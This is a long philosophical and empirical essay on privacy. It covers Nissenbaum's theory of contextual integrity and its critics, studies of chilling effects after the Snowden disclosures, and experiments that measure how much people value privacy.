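Nissenbaum says we have to specify five parameters to tell whether a flow of information follows the norms: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient). A person's role determines how they are counted, so if a woman's doctor is also her neighbour, he is a different recipient when she consults him as a patient than when she talks to him as a neighbour.

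The condition for sharing information may be that the recipient keeps it confidential, pays for it or reveals something similar in return. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the police need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause. The subject's consent is another possible condition, so Nissenbaum treats control as one condition among many. Control suits what friends tell each other about themselves, but not what taxpayers tell the tax office. She also doesn't think consent is always enough. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, she argued that norms for each setting should limit what websites may collect and share.

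Suppose Anna is pregnant. The table shows four flows of this information. In each one, Anna is the subject and the type of information is the same.

| Sender | Recipient | Condition | Do ordinary norms allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Her doctor | In confidence | Yes |
| Her doctor | Her employer | Without asking Anna | No |
| A shop | An advertiser | For payment | Probably not |
| A friend of Anna's | Another friend | As a secret | Not if Anna wanted to tell people herself |

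Changing one parameter often changes the answer. If Anna tells her doctor in confidence that a colleague is pregnant, only the subject is different, but she is gossiping. If the doctor tells Anna's midwife instead of her employer, he is doing his job. He may tell the employer if Anna has asked him to, perhaps because she works with dangerous chemicals. The shop might be free to sell the advertiser a different type of information, such as which vitamins Anna buys. If Anna tells the second friend herself, nobody can object, though the friend learns the same secret.

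The shop in this example is realistic. The American retailer Target analysed its customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Most people accept that a shop knows what it has sold them, but Nissenbaum denies that the norms for shopping records therefore apply to a pregnancy inferred from them. She thinks there may even be a case for restricting what happens to the shopping records because of what they can reveal.

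The five parameters also help to explain what is wrong with some surveillance in public. When a video camera replaces a passer-by, people in the street can no longer see who is looking at them, so the watching no longer meets the condition of being mutual. Similarly, Nissenbaum distinguishes ten people who each see what is in someone's shopping trolley on a different occasion from one company that records it every time. Her theory also easily explains why the choir conductor was wrong to tell the other singers what was in a woman's medical records. However kind the singers were, he had moved information from health care into a choir.

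The five parameters do not include what the recipient does with the information, whereas under premise 1 privacy matters only because of misuse. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use to the list, because American privacy rules on health and finance often mention it, and she is increasingly persuaded. One of her reasons is that a company can get around limits on sharing data by buying the company that holds it. Adding use would not turn her theory into the narrow instrumental view, because sending information to the wrong recipient could still breach a norm even if the recipient did nothing with it.

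### Judging the norms themselves

Nissenbaum treats a new practice that breaches an existing norm as suspect, but not automatically as a violation of privacy. Otherwise, even an improvement on the norm would count as a violation. She presumes in favour of the old norm because she thinks it usually reflects a compromise among people with different interests. To decide whether the new practice overcomes this presumption, she considers the interests of the people affected, moral and political values such as autonomy and freedom of speech, and the purposes of the setting.

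Suppose doctors start reporting pregnancies to public health officials, who want to know whether something in the local water causes miscarriages. This breaks the norm of medical confidentiality, and some women would rather the officials didn't know they were pregnant. But the reports may help the officials find contamination, and preventing illness is one of the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum accepts that such purposes can sometimes override the wishes of individual patients.

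Now suppose the doctors report pregnancies to employers instead. Employers would also benefit, since they could plan for absences, and someone who weighed only their interests against the women's might find the decision close. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them. They then endanger other people's health as well as their own, so such reporting works against the purposes of health care.

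A flow of information can also fail this evaluation without harming anyone. Suppose Anna's doctor mentions her pregnancy to his brother, who lives abroad, has never met her and forgets about it by morning. The doctor has broken a norm, and health care did not require him to. Nissenbaum's theory therefore implies that he violated Anna's privacy, although she is no worse off.

But much of Nissenbaum's case for doctors keeping to the norm is based on its results, such as patients' willingness to be honest. In this respect, her theory resembles Gardner's results-based justification of property rules, under which even a harmless intruder does wrong. A defender of premise 1 could accept such a theory if the only results that mattered were fewer frauds, blackmails and dismissals. Nissenbaum counts many more, including free thought and the success of schools and elections, so her theory fits the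 wide instrumental view better.

Some norms may also be parts of a setting and not just means to its purposes. One of Nissenbaum's examples of a breach is a priest who repeats what he heard in confession. This may make other people less willing to confess. But if priests were free to repeat whatever they heard, it is doubtful that talking to them would still be confession in the full sense. If it wouldn't be, confidentiality has constitutive value as a part of confession. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this but doesn't depend on it, so it is neither clearly instrumental nor clearly opposed to instrumental views.

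### What people object to in surveys

If Nissenbaum is right, there is little point in asking people how "sensitive" their health information is without saying who will receive it. Martin and Nissenbaum tested this in *Measuring Privacy* (2016) by asking 569 people to rate how well short scenarios met their privacy expectations. They systematically varied who received the information and how the recipient used it, and the ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people consistently ranked some types of information as more sensitive than others, but that their reactions changed considerably when they knew the recipient, for example when health information went to an advertiser rather than a physician.

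Martin and Nissenbaum also sorted the respondents into the groups Alan Westin had used in his surveys: privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". The groups mattered relatively little. On average, even the "unconcerned" rated the scenarios as failing to meet their expectations, and people in all three groups largely agreed about what counts as a violation. Martin also reports support for Nissenbaum's theory from a survey about mobile phones, in which 1,915 people rated 77,480 scenarios, about forty each.

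The people in these surveys judged imaginary cases, but they evidently cared about who received information as well as what it was. Their answers are weaker evidence against premise 1, because they have two possible explanations. Someone who minds an advertiser knowing about her illness may think the advertiser has no business knowing, or she may expect the advertiser to exploit her and the physician to help her. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to describe an advertiser who will never do anything with the information, and get people to believe it.

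### Contested norms and unjust ones

In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), the sociologist James Rule objects that Nissenbaum relies on norms that people don't agree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that most social norms are "volatile and highly contested", particularly in fast-changing areas such as privacy. If he is right, it may be impossible to say whether a new practice breaks a setting's norms.

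*Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (Prégent, 2025) develops this objection with one of Nissenbaum's own examples. Nissenbaum compared internet searches with library loans. Librarians have a code that requires them to keep borrowers' records strictly confidential, so she concluded that search companies should treat people's searches similarly. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act allowed the American government to obtain library records, and someone more worried about terrorism could have taken that as the prevailing norm. Prégent adds that one could have compared search engines with newspapers or television, where openness is the rule. Monitoring people's searches might then have seemed to break no norm, and nobody would have gone on to evaluate it.

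Nissenbaum has since dropped the requirement to find an older practice for comparison. We can describe a new flow by its five parameters and then evaluate it directly in terms of interests, values and purposes. This removes the need to choose between libraries and newspapers as the comparison, but the result then depends entirely on the evaluation, where Rule expects just as much disagreement. Nissenbaum says that the purposes of American health care include curing illness and relieving suffering. Prégent points out that someone could conclude from how the system works that it values efficiency and getting drugs to market quickly. Rule thinks arguments about such purposes can at best be friendly persuasion and will not reveal a single right answer.

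The agreement among Martin and Nissenbaum's respondents is some evidence against Rule, although people who agree about what companies should do with consumers' information may still disagree about terrorists' library loans. Nissenbaum can also point out that other theories face similar disagreements, since people who think privacy is a matter of dignity or autonomy argue about what those require. Rule's objection is a good reason not to expect Nissenbaum's theory to settle hard cases by itself, but it doesn't show that there are no easy ones. For example, hardly anyone on either side of the Patriot Act debate thinks a librarian may tell her friends what the mayor has been reading.

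Judith DeCew's objection applies even where everybody knows the norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worries that a setting's norms may be unethical and that people could still defend them by appealing to the setting's integrity. Her example is the traditional family. Suppose the norm in a town is not to tell outsiders what happens at home, and a wife tells a neighbour that her husband beats her. If we consider only the existing norms, she has violated his privacy.

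Nissenbaum would go on to evaluate the existing norm. She grants that critics may think existing norms suit powerful people, and hopes that her method can expose "the tyranny of convention". In this case it can, because the wife's safety and her equality with her husband clearly outweigh his interest in silence. But if people in the town think that families exist partly to uphold the husband's authority, the purposes of the setting count in favour of silence, and only a more general value such as equality counts against it. Nissenbaum could deny that families have this purpose, but she would then be saying what families ought to be like, which Rule thinks she cannot get from a description of what they are like.

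### A society whose norms allow everything

Suppose that over several generations a country's norms came to allow anyone to know anything about anyone. Anna's colleagues learn that she is pregnant as soon as she does, and nobody finds this odd. This flow of information breaks no existing norm. If anything, Anna would break a norm by trying to keep her pregnancy to herself, since norms can require disclosure, as they do for taxable income. Prégent credits the legal scholar Lisa Austin with a similar point: once a society has grown used to public surveillance, Nissenbaum's theory cannot explain what is wrong with it in terms of privacy.

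How the country became so open makes a difference. If a government had opened everyone's medical records overnight, the old norm of confidentiality would have counted heavily against the change. If the records had opened gradually, and people had grown used to each change before the next, each step could have stayed close to the norms of the day. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) predicts that a legal standard based on the theory would systematically favour companies that want people's data, and gradual change is one way this could happen. It seems arbitrary that the speed of the change should determine whether complete openness is objectionable.

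Nissenbaum can reply that we should evaluate the country's norms themselves, however old they are. But suppose that its people also never misuse what they know. Her main argument for medical confidentiality is then much weaker, because patients have no reason to fear employers or insurers. But a man may still put off a test for an inherited disease if his mother will see the result as soon as he does, because he knows she would blame herself for passing it on. He then goes without treatment he may need, so health care fails at one of its purposes although nobody has misused anything. How often this would happen depends on how much people still mind what others know, and after several generations they might not mind very much.

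The purposes of a setting can change along with its norms. Prégent argues that some technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, disrupt both at once, so for a while there is no settled standard to judge them by. In the open country, norms and purposes have settled again. Friends there may no longer expect to confide in one another and may value friendship for the things they do together, so openness doesn't interfere with friendship as they understand it. To criticise them, Nissenbaum would have to argue that friendship without confidences is a poorer kind of friendship, or that people who can keep nothing to themselves lack autonomy. She may well be right, but she would need the sort of argument that Fried and Roessler give, because the norms and purposes of the country's own settings would no longer support her criticism.

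Her early description of public surveillance as a kind of tyranny would not help much either. Walzer used that word for people who use an advantage in one sphere to gain power in another, as when a rich man buys political office. In a country where nobody misuses information, Anna's employer knows about her pregnancy but never lets it affect her career.

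## How people change when they know they may be watched

Anna's employer never lets her pregnancy affect her career, but she may still avoid reading about miscarriage on her office computer because she thinks someone may be looking. Avoiding something lawful for this reason is called a chilling effect. A country full of people like Anna would lose something even if nobody misused what they learned by watching.

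American judges have doubted whether this kind of loss counts. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenging the US Army's collection of information about civilians argued that it chilled their speech. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" could not substitute for a specific, objective harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court called injuries based on such fears self-inflicted. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) discusses both cases and explains that evidence of a chill is hard to find because researchers have to count things that people would have said or read but didn't.

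On 6 June 2013, four months after *Clapper*, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine companies, including Microsoft and Google. The agency's slides dated its collection from Google to January 2009, but most people found out about the surveillance only in June 2013. This gave researchers an unusual opportunity. If people suddenly changed what they read after the leaks, the likely cause was learning about the surveillance, which was already years old.

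### Wikipedia readers

Penney counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million views in total. He chose articles that matched the "terrorism" keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The keywords included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Nigeria" and "pirates".

Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney calls this a drop of about 19.5 per cent, though his figures work out at 19.0. An average can't show whether readers left suddenly or drifted away, so he also fitted an equation of this form:

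views in month *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *t* + *b*₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + *b*₃ × (months since the disclosures)

Here *b*₁ is the monthly trend before June 2013, *b*₂ is the sudden change in June, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend. The trend after the disclosures is therefore *b*₁ + *b*₃.

| Articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
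| All 48 | 995,085 views (over 30 per cent) | +47,038 | No significant change |
| 47, leaving out "Hamas" | 693,617 views (just under 25 per cent) | +41,421 | −26,092 |
| The 30 that raters found more sensitive | 225,867 views (about 26 per cent) | +26,130 | −12,030 |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15 per cent | +114 million | No significant change |

Press accounts have added to the confusion about these numbers. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* quotes a draft that puts the fall at 20 per cent when the Hamas article is excluded, whereas the published paper puts it at just under 25 per cent.

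Penney left out the Hamas article because two wars between Israel and Hamas had inflated its traffic. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. The second spike came near the end of the series, so it pulled the later trend upwards. There are good statistical reasons to remove the article, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on removing it. The sudden fall appears with or without it. The second spike also shows that, a year after the disclosures, hundreds of thousands of people were still willing to read about Hamas when they had a pressing reason to.

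The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem. If all of English Wikipedia lost 15 per cent of its traffic in June 2013, fear of the NSA is unlikely to explain the whole fall in visits to articles about terrorism. Penney subtracts the 15 per cent and attributes the remaining 10 or so to the disclosures. He also found that views of 34 articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", which should not have worried anyone, fell by only 2 per cent.

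A comparison with articles about security agencies is less clear. After Penney removed two outliers, views of these articles fell by just over 19 per cent. He writes that this fall is not statistically significant, but the p-value in his table is 0.010, which is significant by his own standard. When he corrects for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the security articles show no clear change, while the fall for the terrorism articles is still about 25 per cent. The corrected figures support his conclusion, but less strongly than his text suggests.

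Penney couldn't tell which countries the readers were in or whether they had found the same information elsewhere. His series also contains only one earlier June, so it does little to rule out an ordinary summer dip, such as one caused by students going on holiday. But a moderate chilling effect is still the most natural reading of the results.

### Google searches, and whether the dip was brief

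In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Department of Homeland Security, Google's list of the year's most popular searches, and a group of young people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whom they asked for embarrassing ones. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on several measures, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or with a friend.

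After the disclosures, searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user into trouble with the government fell by about two points, on an index that averaged 13. Marthews and Tucker put the fall at roughly 10 per cent. Tucker's earlier summary, which Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gave a figure of about 5 per cent for the United States. In the other ten countries, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend, such as "eating disorder". The NSA had no obvious reason to tell users' friends about these searches, so users may have been reacting to the thought of being seen rather than to a particular threat, or they may have had only a vague idea of what the NSA does.

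StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, noted that in the early results, searches in other categories had fallen in a similar way. If people were also searching less for things that no intelligence agency cares about, perhaps something other than surveillance caused the fall. Marthews and Tucker partly address this in the 2015 version of their study. They compare sensitive terms with other terms in the same week, so a fall that affected all searches equally would cancel out. They also repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect. This makes a summer dip a less likely explanation for their results than for Penney's.

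Techdirt reported, citing Penney, that the fall in Google searches was short-lived. In the published paper, Penney says only that the Google data end in December 2013, so they don't show what happened next. The effect didn't fade during 2013. For each extra point on the five-point scale of government trouble, the American index fell by 2.0 points in the first five weeks and by 2.2 points over the whole period to December.

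In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), Sören Preibusch found a short-lived reaction among American internet users. He tracked their searches on Microsoft's Bing and their use of anonymous browsing tools for thirty weeks after Snowden's disclosures. The share of people searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the birth of Prince George in July 2013 raised searches about the royal baby by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent but returned to their earlier level or below it by the second week. Tor, a network that conceals what its users are browsing, gained no more than 15,000 American users.

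Preibusch measured something different from the other two studies, though his results are often set against theirs. He shows that few people took active steps to protect themselves, such as looking up "privacy" or installing Tor. This doesn't tell us how many quietly avoided a subject, since someone can stop looking up dirty bombs without doing either. Avoiding a subject is also much easier, because it takes no technical skill and nobody notices it.

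### What people do when reminded

Studies of web traffic can't show why any particular person avoided a page. Experiments are better at this because researchers can remind only some participants of surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff ran one for *Under Surveillance* (2016). According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she started from the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them.

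In January 2015, 255 American adults filled in an online questionnaire. Of these, 121 chosen at random read three times that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how likely they would be to comment on it, like it, share it or write their own post. They also gave their opinion of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought.

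The reminder made a difference only in combination with people's other opinions. Most of the sample considered government surveillance justified, and these were the people most inclined to say that they had nothing to hide. The reminder made them less willing to speak if they thought they were in the minority. It did not affect those who firmly rejected surveillance.

This result is striking but needs replicating. Stoycheff tested for a difference that depended on three things at once, and 255 people is a small sample for that. Some participants had already read the reminder when she asked whether surveillance was justified, which could have changed their answers and therefore their grouping. Participants also only said what they would do about a hypothetical post.

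Surveys have given mixed results. Marthews and Tucker mention one by the American writers' organisation PEN, in which 28 per cent of responding members said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, a group with more reason than most to worry. About 71 per cent believed the government was monitoring Muslims online, yet 89 per cent said they had changed nothing. Some may have been careful already, and some may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they were avoiding scrutiny. But explaining away every null result like this would be a mistake, because then no survey could count against chilling effects.

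Penney also mentions an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013), who found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. They warned that participants had chosen whether to accept the exposure, so those who accepted it may already have been unusually conformist.

### Ten homes and a police state

The web studies concern a watcher most people will never meet. *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a release from Aalto University, describes a study of surveillance inside the home. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged what people did on their computers, phones and televisions. The twelve participants reported on their experience every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

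The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the participants. It did not cause mental health problems on the scale of depression or alcoholism. One household left after six months because its members could no longer bear the loss of privacy. Almost everyone changed their behaviour to control what the system could pick up, by hiding from the sensors or doing some things outside the home. The recording of nudity and sex particularly troubled them, but they also found the computer logging as disturbing as the cameras, which surprised the researchers.

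The effects levelled off after about three months. The researchers' explanation was that participants had learned to keep the intrusion at a level they could tolerate, though the levelling off could also mean that people get used to being watched. Oulasvirta said these new habits made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. If a friend turned up in tears, for example, participants might not be able to take the conversation somewhere else, as they usually did with personal matters. In a completely transparent society there would be nowhere else to go, so people might not adapt as these participants did.

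Twelve people are too few to support precise conclusions, and all of them had answered an advertisement. People who volunteer for a study like this are probably more relaxed about cameras than the average person, so the effects may well be larger in the general population. The study is unusually relevant to harmless transparency because the participants knew exactly who was watching and why, and the researchers had made careful ethical and legal preparations. Almost all the participants changed their behaviour even though nobody was likely to blackmail them or tell their employers anything.

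East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited many informers, more in some areas than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses these differences to estimate how spying affected people after the country ceased to exist. Areas with many informers might already have differed from other areas, perhaps because they had more dissidents, so the study compares nearby places on opposite sides of an administrative border. It combines this with a second statistical technique for separating the effect of spying from its causes.

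Lichter and colleagues found in a 2021 study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* that parts of East Germany with more Stasi informers had lower trust, both in other people and in institutions, long after reunification. These places also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and fewer self-employed people. The study is better evidence that surveillance can do lasting damage than that being watched is enough to cause it, because the Stasi also persecuted people. Someone who stopped trusting his neighbours in 1985 may have done so because one of them had informed on him and he lost his job as a result. A defender of premise 1, the claim that privacy matters only because other people can use information to do harm, can easily explain that.

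### Telling things to chatbots

People don't always become guarded when they know a record exists. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health said they worried about surveillance and prosecution, but also that the chatbots drew more out of them by asking follow-up questions, as an attentive friend would. The paper concludes that this creates a false sense of intimacy and therefore of safety. It found no evidence that popular chatbots were spying on their users for the police, but notes that the police can subpoena the companies' records.

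A woman in this position may tell a chatbot more than she would type into a search engine, although both leave a record. People seem to hold back according to how vividly they imagine a watcher, which can differ a great deal from how much anyone can actually see. A company could therefore get its users to hold back less just by making its product friendlier, without giving them any more privacy.

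Major American AI companies now have policies on referring private conversations to the authorities on their own initiative. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) evaluates these policies using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. If news reports made the policies as well known as the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, some people would probably stop asking about lawful subjects that sound suspicious, such as how nerve agents work. A student who avoided such a question while trying to understand a news story would learn less, even if no company ever reported a student.

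### When watching improves behaviour

It isn't always a loss when people stop doing something because they may be watched. In the comments below Techdirt's article, one reader compared online surveillance to a policeman with a radar gun, who worries only speeding drivers. Another replied that reading Wikipedia, unlike speeding, is legal. He thought a better comparison would be police who ticketed red cars more often, so that people stopped buying them.

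The second reader is right about what a chilling effect is, but the first has a point too. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, which is why we have them. A man who would otherwise read his wife's messages may leave her phone alone if he thinks she would find out. If a transparent society discouraged enough such harmful behaviour, its members might gain more than they lost.

People who are watched avoid whatever they think the watcher will dislike, whether or not it is bad. Suppose a call centre records its staff. An employee who used to be rude to customers may become polite. A colleague who used to leave the script to help confused callers may stop, because she can't be sure how her manager will take it. That change is for the worse, but the manager may notice only the first employee's improvement. Stoycheff's results suggest the same problem with opinions, since the reminder mainly discouraged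 people who thought they were in the minority. Minority opinions are often wrong, but people can't find out which are right if nobody voices them.

### Secret surveillance chills no one

A chilling effect depends on what people believe, not on whether anyone is actually watching.

| | She thinks someone is watching | She doesn't think so |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is watching** | PRISM after June 2013: she may avoid some subjects | PRISM before June 2013: she reads what she likes |
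| **Nobody is watching** | A dummy camera: she may still behave differently | She reads what she likes |

So chilling effects can't explain what is wrong with surveillance that stays secret. Most opponents of PRISM think the NSA was already doing something wrong in 2012, when people still read about dirty bombs without worrying about being watched. If chilling effects were the only objection, the NSA's real mistake would have been to let Snowden copy the files, and the newspapers would have done the damage by publishing them, which hardly any opponent of the programme would accept.

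They could reply that secret programmes tend to leak, so a government that starts one risks chilling behaviour later, or that people who know their government keeps such secrets may become generally suspicious. Both are reasonable objections to real programmes, but neither applies to one that never leaks and that nobody suspects. Perfect voyeurism raised the same difficulty. Anyone who objects to perfectly secret surveillance has to appeal to something else, such as disrespect for the people watched or the power it gives the watcher.

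The distinction also makes surveillance harder to challenge in court. Penney cites the legal scholar Neil Richards, who calls it a "brutal paradox" that litigants must prove harm from a secret programme when only the government knows whom it has watched. Once the programme becomes public, litigants can show that people changed their behaviour, but under *Clapper* a court may treat that harm as self-inflicted.

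### Whether people would relax if they trusted the watcher

Surveillance that people know about can make them hold back even if nobody misuses it. For a transparent society to be harmless, its members would have to behave well and be confident that everyone would continue to do so. Penney points out that there is little sign of anyone being punished for reading Wikipedia before, during or after June 2013, yet views of the terrorism articles fell, so the apparent lack of punishment did not reassure everyone.

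A defender of premise 1 can accept all this. On this view, people avoid sensitive subjects because they are afraid of what others might do with the information, and they would stop being afraid if they knew that nobody would act on it. The web studies can't rule this out. Penney doubts that fear of prosecution fully explains his results, partly because the people who rated the 48 topics didn't think that reading about them was likely to get them into trouble. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated that likelihood at 1.95 on average, but rated their likelihood of avoiding the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online at 2.62. He prefers the legal scholar Daniel Solove's explanation that people worry about things like embarrassing disclosures, fraud or being labelled as deviants, but these are mostly fears of misuse too.

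The Finnish homes study is some evidence that people mind being watched for reasons other than fear of misuse. Its participants had little to fear from the researchers but still strongly minded being recorded naked. Stoycheff's experiment may point the same way, since the people who accepted surveillance were the ones it silenced. But people can think surveillance is necessary and still fear it, just as many people fear surgery, so the experiment is little evidence that those participants trusted whoever might be watching.

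Fear of what a watcher will do is different from concern about what she will think. Suppose a man of sixty is learning to dance and practises in his kitchen with the blinds down. His neighbours are kind and would never laugh at him or film him. He may be completely sure of this and still not want them to see. If they could see, he might practise only the steps he already knew, or give up. Trusting his neighbours removes the fear that they will mistreat him, but it doesn't make him indifferent to their opinion. If anything, he cares more about the opinion of people he likes and trusts than about that of an official he will never meet.

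This suggests that trust would work better in some cases than in others. If people were certain that an intelligence agency would act on their searches only to stop a bombing, many would probably stop thinking about the surveillance. The man in the kitchen would be harder to reassure, and a society in which everyone could see everything would contain many more watchers like his neighbours than like the NSA. His reluctance supports the wide instrumental view, on which privacy is a means to many goods, because privacy lets him practise something he does badly until he improves.

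He might get over it. People who grew up without blinds might dance badly in front of each other without embarrassment, and be better off for it. Or they might never take up anything they couldn't already do well, and not notice they were missing anything. It would be hard to tell which had happened by asking them. Someone who has never considered an unpopular opinion, because everyone would have seen her considering it, won't report that surveillance stopped her from expressing one.

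## Whether people value privacy when disclosure costs them nothing

The man who practises dancing behind his blinds is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show whether real people want privacy from those who would never hurt them. To test Posner's assumption that people want privacy only as a means, researchers must ensure that people would lose nothing by disclosing a fact, then see whether they still refuse.

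Another Chicago economist, Gary Becker, suggested in 1980 that people object to intrusions partly because they value privacy as a good in itself and partly because it helps them get away with wrongdoing. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin 2021) describes an experiment that measured the two motives separately.

### A stranger asks for your income

Participants first filled in what looked like an ordinary market research survey from the University of Chicago. It asked about smartwatches and their plans to buy digital devices, then about personal details such as income, ethnicity, postcode and children. They could answer "prefer not to say". They were told only after finishing that a smartwatch manufacturer, which was fictitious, wanted their answers to help it design products. They ticked a box for each answer they were willing to share, and could not go back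 to change their answers. Lin therefore knew what people were withholding, which a company making the same request would not.

In the paid versions, each answer a participant shared raised her chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. In one group, what participants answered did not affect the reward. In the other group, the company paid more to people with high incomes who meant to buy a device soon, and less to unlikely customers. A poor participant in the second group had an economic reason to hide her income, but nobody in the first group did.

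In Lin's model, a person shares a fact only if the payment *P* exceeds *c* + *D*, where *c* is her taste for keeping the fact to herself and *D* is the economic loss she expects from what it reveals. *D* is negative if the fact makes her look like a good customer.

Suppose the company offers two people $1.50 each to disclose their incomes, and each would lose $2.00 in rewards by revealing a low income. One cares only about the rewards, while the other also dislikes telling strangers what she earns and has a *c* of $1.87.

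| | If *D* is $2.00 | If *D* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = $0 | 1.50 − 0 − 2.00 = −$0.50, so he refuses | 1.50 − 0 − 0 = $1.50, so he shares |
| *c* = $1.87 | 1.50 − 1.87 − 2.00 = −$2.37, so she refuses | 1.50 − 1.87 − 0 = −$0.37, so she refuses |

When disclosure is expensive, both people refuse to share, so we can learn little about people's motives from everyday secrecy. Once the cost of disclosure, *D*, falls to zero, he shares, but she still refuses unless the company offers her more than $1.87.

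Lin analysed the choices of 2,583 people. When the boxes were unticked by default, and people had nothing to lose by sharing and were paid nothing for it, 50 per cent shared their gender, 36 per cent their income and 29 per cent the number of children they had. An average payment of about 33 cents per answer raised these figures to 70, 56 and 53 per cent. Lin used such differences to estimate that the mean value of *c* ranged from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about children, and was $1.87 for income.

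*c* varied a great deal from person to person. Its 97.5th percentile ranged from $2.19 for gender to $5.08 for plans to buy a device, according to the manuscript's table, though the introduction calls these figures the 95th percentile. Some people had a slightly negative *c* for gender and age, perhaps because they liked the idea of helping with research.

The economic incentive also led likely buyers to share their plans more often and unlikely buyers to share theirs less often. But richer and poorer people behaved similarly when asked about their incomes. Lin suggests that richer people, who stood to gain by revealing their incomes, also had a stronger preference for keeping them private. If so, a company that took every refusal as a sign of poverty would often be wrong. The manuscript is not entirely consistent about this, since it elsewhere describes people with a strong preference for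 privacy as less wealthy.

### A tick in a box

Lin also tried the experiment with every box ticked from the start. Almost everyone then shared everything, whatever the payment, and the estimates of *c* became negative for all nine facts. A stable preference for privacy should not disappear because the boxes are already ticked. When the boxes started blank, some participants who left them unticked probably couldn't be bothered to tick them, or took the blank boxes as a hint about what most people do.

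Participants guarded information about their children much more than their gender. Laziness alone can't explain this difference, because a lazy participant would skip every box alike. People seem to have some preference for keeping certain facts private, but Lin's dollar figures measure it very imprecisely.

An earlier experiment, reported in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), found that such prices are unstable. Researchers offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Most of the women chose between a $10 card that left their purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Some received one card first and could swap it for the other. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 per cent kept it, turning down an extra $2, but only 9.7 per cent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

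Both groups chose between the same two cards, so under standard economic theory about the same share in both groups should have ended up with each card. The order in which the researchers described the cards also seemed to matter. Among women who simply chose a card, 42.2 per cent took the anonymous one when it was described first and 26.7 per cent when it was described second, though this difference was only marginally significant.

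Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* and found an even larger gap. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. People generally ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, but often only about twice as much.

The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Acquisti and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, that sellers name a high price to signal that "their dignity is not for sale". Buyers may name a low one because they object to having to pay for privacy. If Frederick is right, neither figure measures how much the person values privacy, and a demand for $80 may be a polite refusal to sell.

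The size of the payment may also matter less than Lin's model implies. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), people were 12 to 25 percentage points more willing to share their data when offered money than when asked to donate it, but suggesting a higher price had no further effect.

Still, however the mall experiment framed the choice, some women gave up $2 to stay anonymous. They had little obvious reason to fear the researchers, but the card's description said only that their names "will be linked" to their purchases, so some may have imagined that someone more dangerous would see the information.

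### What the taste for privacy may contain

The same worry applies to Lin's *c*, which covers every reason for refusing except the economic loss in the experiment. Lin argues that *c* reflects more than a vague fear of consequences, because participants didn't know the company, had no reason to expect further dealings with it, and were told plainly what the data was for. This makes some fears less likely, but a mother could still worry that a hacker would find out about her children. Many participants called the request for that information "irrelevant" and "improper", which sounds more like an objection to a watch company asking than like fear, though one person can feel both.

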